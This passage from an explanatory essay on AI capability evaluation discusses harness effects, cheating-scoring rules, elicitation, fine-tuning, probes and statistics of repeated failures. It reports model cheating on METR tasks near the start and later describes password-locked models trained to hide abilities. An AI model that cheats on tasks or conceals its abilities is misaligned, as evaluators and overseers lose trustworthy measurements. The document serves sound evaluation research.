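| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is nearly seven 40-hour weeks. Someone who chose the rule for counting cheating after seeing these figures could support almost any view of the model. METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is the most defensible result, but METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

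A rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one. If METR marks an attempt as failed because the model cheated, we know that the model did not do the task as instructed, but not whether it could have. When METR discarded the cheating attempts instead, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR thinks that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so none of the three figures describes the model alone.

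The pass mark can change a conclusion too. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. With a pass mark of 80% of full credit, the success rates of stronger models varied much less from harness to harness than those of weaker ones (a rank correlation of −0.73). When only full credit counted, there was hardly any relationship (+0.16). People who disagree about whether better models depend less on their harnesses could therefore each choose a pass mark that supports their view.

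In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of work. He published his plan before collecting the data, and predicted in it that the three leading models would depend less on the harness than the two smaller ones. But Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap he found, with 28 points between its best and worst harnesses on the harder questions. That figure leaves out attempts spoiled by a software bug. Counting them as wrong would halve the gap to 14 points. On the easier questions, leaving them out reduced Opus's gap from 13 points to 3.

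Starace reports the results both ways and lists where he departed from his plan. In one departure, his simplest harness had different web tools from the other two, so some of the 28 points may be due to the tools rather than to how the harness organised the work. Preregistering the plan made this mistake easy for readers to see.

Testers also need to set the budget carefully. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), the coding model Devstral more than doubled its number of complete solutions when the harness managed its context better. The context window held only 20,480 tokens, however, and the paper calls for a comparison with larger windows, where the harness might matter less. Outsiders can check such details only if testers record them. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* reviews public claims that AI systems had solved open mathematical problems and finds that the reports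 left out information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools and sources.

### Whether the task is possible through the same interface

Even if a person can complete a task in an ordinary web browser, the task may be impossible with the tools a model has. METR's guidelines for testing models (2024) list several ways a task can be unexpectedly harder for a model. A website may block visitors that behave like bots, a file may be missing, or the people who tried the task may have used information the model never received.

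Testers can check for these problems by giving a person only the text, tools and limits that the model has, or by writing a script that carries out a known solution through the same tools. If either succeeds, the task is possible, unlike Apple's largest river-crossing puzzles.

If a person or a script completes the task, that shows only that it can be done. A person may rely on background knowledge that the task was supposed to supply, and a script already contains the solution. The interface may also be much more awkward for a model than for a person, or the reverse. If a person runs out of time reading a 100,000-token log, a model may still be able to do the task.

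Another model's success through the same interface is better evidence, because that model also has to work from tokens and tool results. However, its developer may have trained it on that interface, which would give it an advantage.

### Several models in several harnesses

A crossed design, which tests every model with every harness, shows whether a failure follows the model, the harness or neither. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues ran each combination four times per task, and their results include examples of all three. The table gives average scores out of 100 for three models on three sets of tasks. LOCA-Bench requires planning over long inputs, ClawMark involves work over several simulated days, and SWE-bench-45 contains 45 programming problems.

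| Tasks | Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCA-Bench | MiniMax M3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 87.0 |
| | Kimi K2.7 | 8.3 | 27.7 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 8.7 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 |
| ClawMark | MiniMax M3 | 54.8 | 69.6 | 62.6 | 58.5 |
| | Kimi K2.7 | 58.7 | 70.4 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 52.7 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 61.2 |
| SWE-bench-45 | MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
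| | Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

On LOCA-Bench, all four models (the table omits one) did much better in Codex CLI than in any other harness, so much of their difficulty in the other three seems to come from the harnesses. On SWE-bench-45, Qwen scored below 27 in every harness, while in OpenCode the other two models in the table scored more than twice as high. That points to a limitation in Qwen, at least in these four harnesses. Each harness ran with its own prompts and methods, so Qwen might do better in one built for it.

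Kimi's results on ClawMark do not fit either explanation. It scored about 12 in Pi CLI and Codex CLI and 59 and 70 in the other two harnesses, while MiniMax and Qwen scored above 50 in all four. The limitation is in the pairing of Kimi with Pi CLI and Codex CLI. If Zhang and colleagues had tested Kimi only in those two, they would have seen 800 attempts with very low scores, nearly all of which finished normally, and could easily have concluded that Kimi was incapable of the work.

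One possible mechanism is that Kimi sometimes reasoned about an action and then ended its reply without taking it or writing anything. This happened in 40.5% of attempts in Pi CLI, 6.75% in Codex CLI and none in the other two harnesses. But within each harness, these attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the rest, so the missing actions explain very little of the gap. The experiment shows that the problem is in the pairing of model and harness, but its cause is still unknown.

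Small differences are much harder to interpret. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for running each combination of model and harness only once or twice. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in three harnesses differed by up to 7.2 points, but each combination was run only once, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

Even a reliable difference between two harnesses does not show which feature is responsible. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) points out that each harness combines its own instructions, tools, context handling and stopping rule. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) addresses this problem by testing all 32 combinations of five components. It reports 183 cases in which a component helped more when more of the others were present. An engineer who adds components one at a time and keeps only those that help immediately could therefore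 miss the best combination.

### Paying another team to get a success

When people conclude that a model cannot do something, others are better placed to look for a way to make it succeed. METR's guidelines suggest that another team try to improve the score significantly. If that team has enough time, money and expertise and still fails, it becomes much less plausible that a slightly better prompt or harness would have worked.

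The effort put into elicitation can greatly affect a model's performance. Starace cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as training them with five to twenty times more computation.

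METR also suggests testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the team cannot find an ability known to be there, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that the ability is missing. This is a good check, although a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than one that is merely difficult to use.

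A team that earns money only for successes has an incentive to put the answers in the prompt or to keep trying set-ups until one succeeds by luck. Critics should therefore be able to inspect its prompts and harness, and the final test should use tasks the team has not seen. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that failing to keep test tasks separate from tuning tasks is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning, 20% to 30% for the final test, and a few others for early exploration. It also says that scoring should be the same for every model, but that prompts may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

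METR's guidelines help sort the remaining failures into three types. "Spurious" failures, such as those caused by a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy, general fix. "Tradeoffs" are failures where a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. "Real" failures have no obvious fix. But METR says a "real" failure may come from the model or from a harness that is not sophisticated enough, so calling a failure "real" doesn't show that the limitation is in the model. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

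The guidelines also allow testers to count an attempt as a success if a spurious failure stopped it. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to avoid underestimating a dangerous model. In a dispute about capability, fixing the cause of the failure and rerunning the attempt would be better, because the model might have failed later for another reason.

### Training on a few examples

If no prompt works, someone can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on a few examples of the task. A large improvement on new questions after ten examples suggests that the model already had most of what it needed, though the examples may also have taught it something.

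The amount of information in the examples gives a rough idea of whether they taught the model an ability or surfaced one it already had. If each answer is one of four options, the answers to ten questions contain at most 20 bits. That is too little to teach the model the answers to a hundred unrelated new questions, but it could be enough to pick out one rule from about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) that the model can already apply. Examples with full worked solutions contain much more information and could teach a method. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to make this distinction precise with formal definitions and proofs.

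Some comparisons can help separate the two explanations. Training another copy of the model on the same questions with the answers shuffled would show how much it gains from learning the format alone. Using the correct examples to train a weaker model that clearly lacks the skill would show how much the examples teach. If the weaker model improves as much as the original, the examples probably taught the skill.

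Fine-tuning can also teach a shortcut. Harding and Sharadin describe how BERT, an older language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words, and it did worse on questions where those rules gave the wrong answer. So the final test should include questions on which the likely shortcuts fail.

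A fine-tuned model has different weights, so strictly speaking its success is not the original model's success. Whether that matters depends on the claim. Someone who buys access to a chatbot may have no way to fine-tune it, and can fairly say that it cannot do the task. But METR recommends allowing for fine-tuning when assessing dangerous abilities, because someone who steals a model or downloads its weights could fine-tune it. Failed fine-tuning is weaker evidence of a limitation in the model than it seems, because the examples or training settings may have been poor.

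### Looking for unused information

Harding and Sharadin allow that a test of capability might examine a network's internal states as well as its output. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small program they train to predict some fact from the network's internal activity.

For the car-wash question, researchers could train a probe on many questions about errands to predict whether an object has to be at the destination, then test it on new questions that the model answers wrongly. If the probe still predicts correctly, the information reached the network and survived at least some of its processing. That would rule out the possibility that the harness dropped it, and make it more plausible that a different prompt could get the model to use it.

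If a model had information but failed to use it, the limitation would still be in the model, because using information depends on the weights as much as having it does. A probe would only help to show whether the model lacked the information or failed to use it.

A sufficiently complex probe can also mislead, because it might infer the requirement from the words of the question even if the network never did. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. If it does equally well there, its success is weak evidence of what the original network learned.

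As with long inputs, finding the information inside the network does not show that the network can use it. A stronger test would change the relevant internal activity and see whether the answer changes from "walk" to "drive" on questions where driving is right, and stays the same on other questions. Outsiders usually cannot run any of these tests on commercial models because they do not have the weights.

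### Proofs about what a transformer can compute

Some claims about what models cannot do rest on mathematics. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers before producing each token. This limits how many operations they can do in sequence. Theorists have proved that, under standard assumptions about the precision of its arithmetic, a transformer that has to answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, roughly those that a circuit can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer.

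Most computer scientists believe that this class excludes some tasks that sound simple, such as tracking where each of five cups ends up after a long series of swaps. Nobody has proved this, so the impossibility is conditional on that belief being correct.

If the belief is right, no prompt can make such a transformer answer immediately and correctly for series of every length. No experiment could rule out every prompt in this way. But the result no longer applies once the model may write intermediate steps. If it writes down the order of the cups after each swap, each step requires only one simple update, and a model with suitable weights can follow a series of any length that fits in the context. The harness usually determines how much a model may write, so whether the same network can do the task could depend on the harness.

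These proofs also concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not show that a particular model must fail on ten swaps. A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training has found them. For example, the theorem does not explain GPT-3's failure on the parity task (deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even), because that problem is inside TC<sup>0</sup>.

### What thirty failures show

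Suppose a model makes 30 independent attempts and fails every time. Its true success rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095

A model that succeeds nearly one time in ten could therefore plausibly fail 30 times in a row. The last column of the table shows why this matters to someone who keeps using the model.

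| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

Thirty failures are strong evidence that a product does not do a task reliably. They are much weaker evidence that the product will never succeed, which is what matters if a single success would be dangerous.

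The limit applies only to the set-up that produced the failures. A different prompt, harness or budget could produce a much higher success rate. As the earlier Bayes' rule example showed, repeating the test in a harness that may be faulty soon stops providing useful evidence about the model.

The upper limit also depends on how the 30 attempts were spread across questions. Thirty attempts at one question put an upper limit on the success rate for that question, while one attempt at each of 30 randomly chosen questions puts an upper limit on the average success rate for questions of that kind. With three attempts at each of ten questions, if the correlation between attempts at the same question is 0.5, the 30 attempts count as only about 15 independent ones, and the upper limit on the average rises to roughly 18%. If the model's settings make it give the same reply every time, 30 attempts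 at one question count as only one.

### Could there always be a better harness?

A defender can accept all these tests and still object that they cover only the harnesses built so far. The objection has some support, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed how the harness handled its history. Anyone who had attributed the earlier score entirely to the model would have been wrong, and nobody can rule out finding another harness change with a similar effect.

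This is a good reason to be cautious about saying a model will never do something. But a claim that sets limits on building the harness can still be refuted, like the earlier one that limited the search to 20 prompts. Suppose a defender predicts that a particular team, with two months and $100,000, will build a general-purpose harness in which the model solves half of a set of unseen tasks. If the team's best harness solves 5%, the prediction was wrong, even if someone builds a better harness a year later.

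Without limits, the claim also stops being about the model, because the harness could do nearly all of the task, as it did in the trade-data test.

The purpose of the claim can help people choose the limits. The AI Security Institute adjusts its elicitation to the skills, knowledge and resources of the people whose misuse it is studying. A company choosing an office assistant might allow its staff an afternoon to adjust the prompts, while someone assessing what a well-funded group of hackers could do should allow much more. The two could reach different conclusions about the same model without disagreeing about the evidence.

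### From results to conclusions

The table shows which conclusion each pattern of results supports, if the differences are too large to be due to chance. In the earlier example, 5 of model A's 70 failures would be attributed to the model, 15 to the harness and 25 to the pairing of model and harness. Both models failed the other 25 tasks in both harnesses, so the cause of those failures remains undecided until someone checks whether the tasks are possible.

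| Pattern of results | Where the limitation is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails in several different harnesses, even after a serious search for one that works, while other models succeed in them | In the model, for that class of harness and that budget | Qwen on SWE-bench-45 comes close, but nobody reported such a search |
| Several models do badly in one harness and well in another | In the harness | LOCA-Bench in DeepAgents compared with Codex CLI |
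| The model fails in a harness where other models succeed, but succeeds in a different harness | In the pairing | Kimi on ClawMark in Pi CLI |
| The task is impossible through the interface, or the grader rejects correct answers | In the test | River crossings with six pairs and a boat for three |
| Every model fails in every harness, but a person succeeds through the same interface | Undecided: the models may share a limitation, or the harnesses may | A new benchmark that no system can yet do |
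| One model fails in one harness, and nobody has tried anything else | Undecided | A screenshot of a chatbot's mistake |
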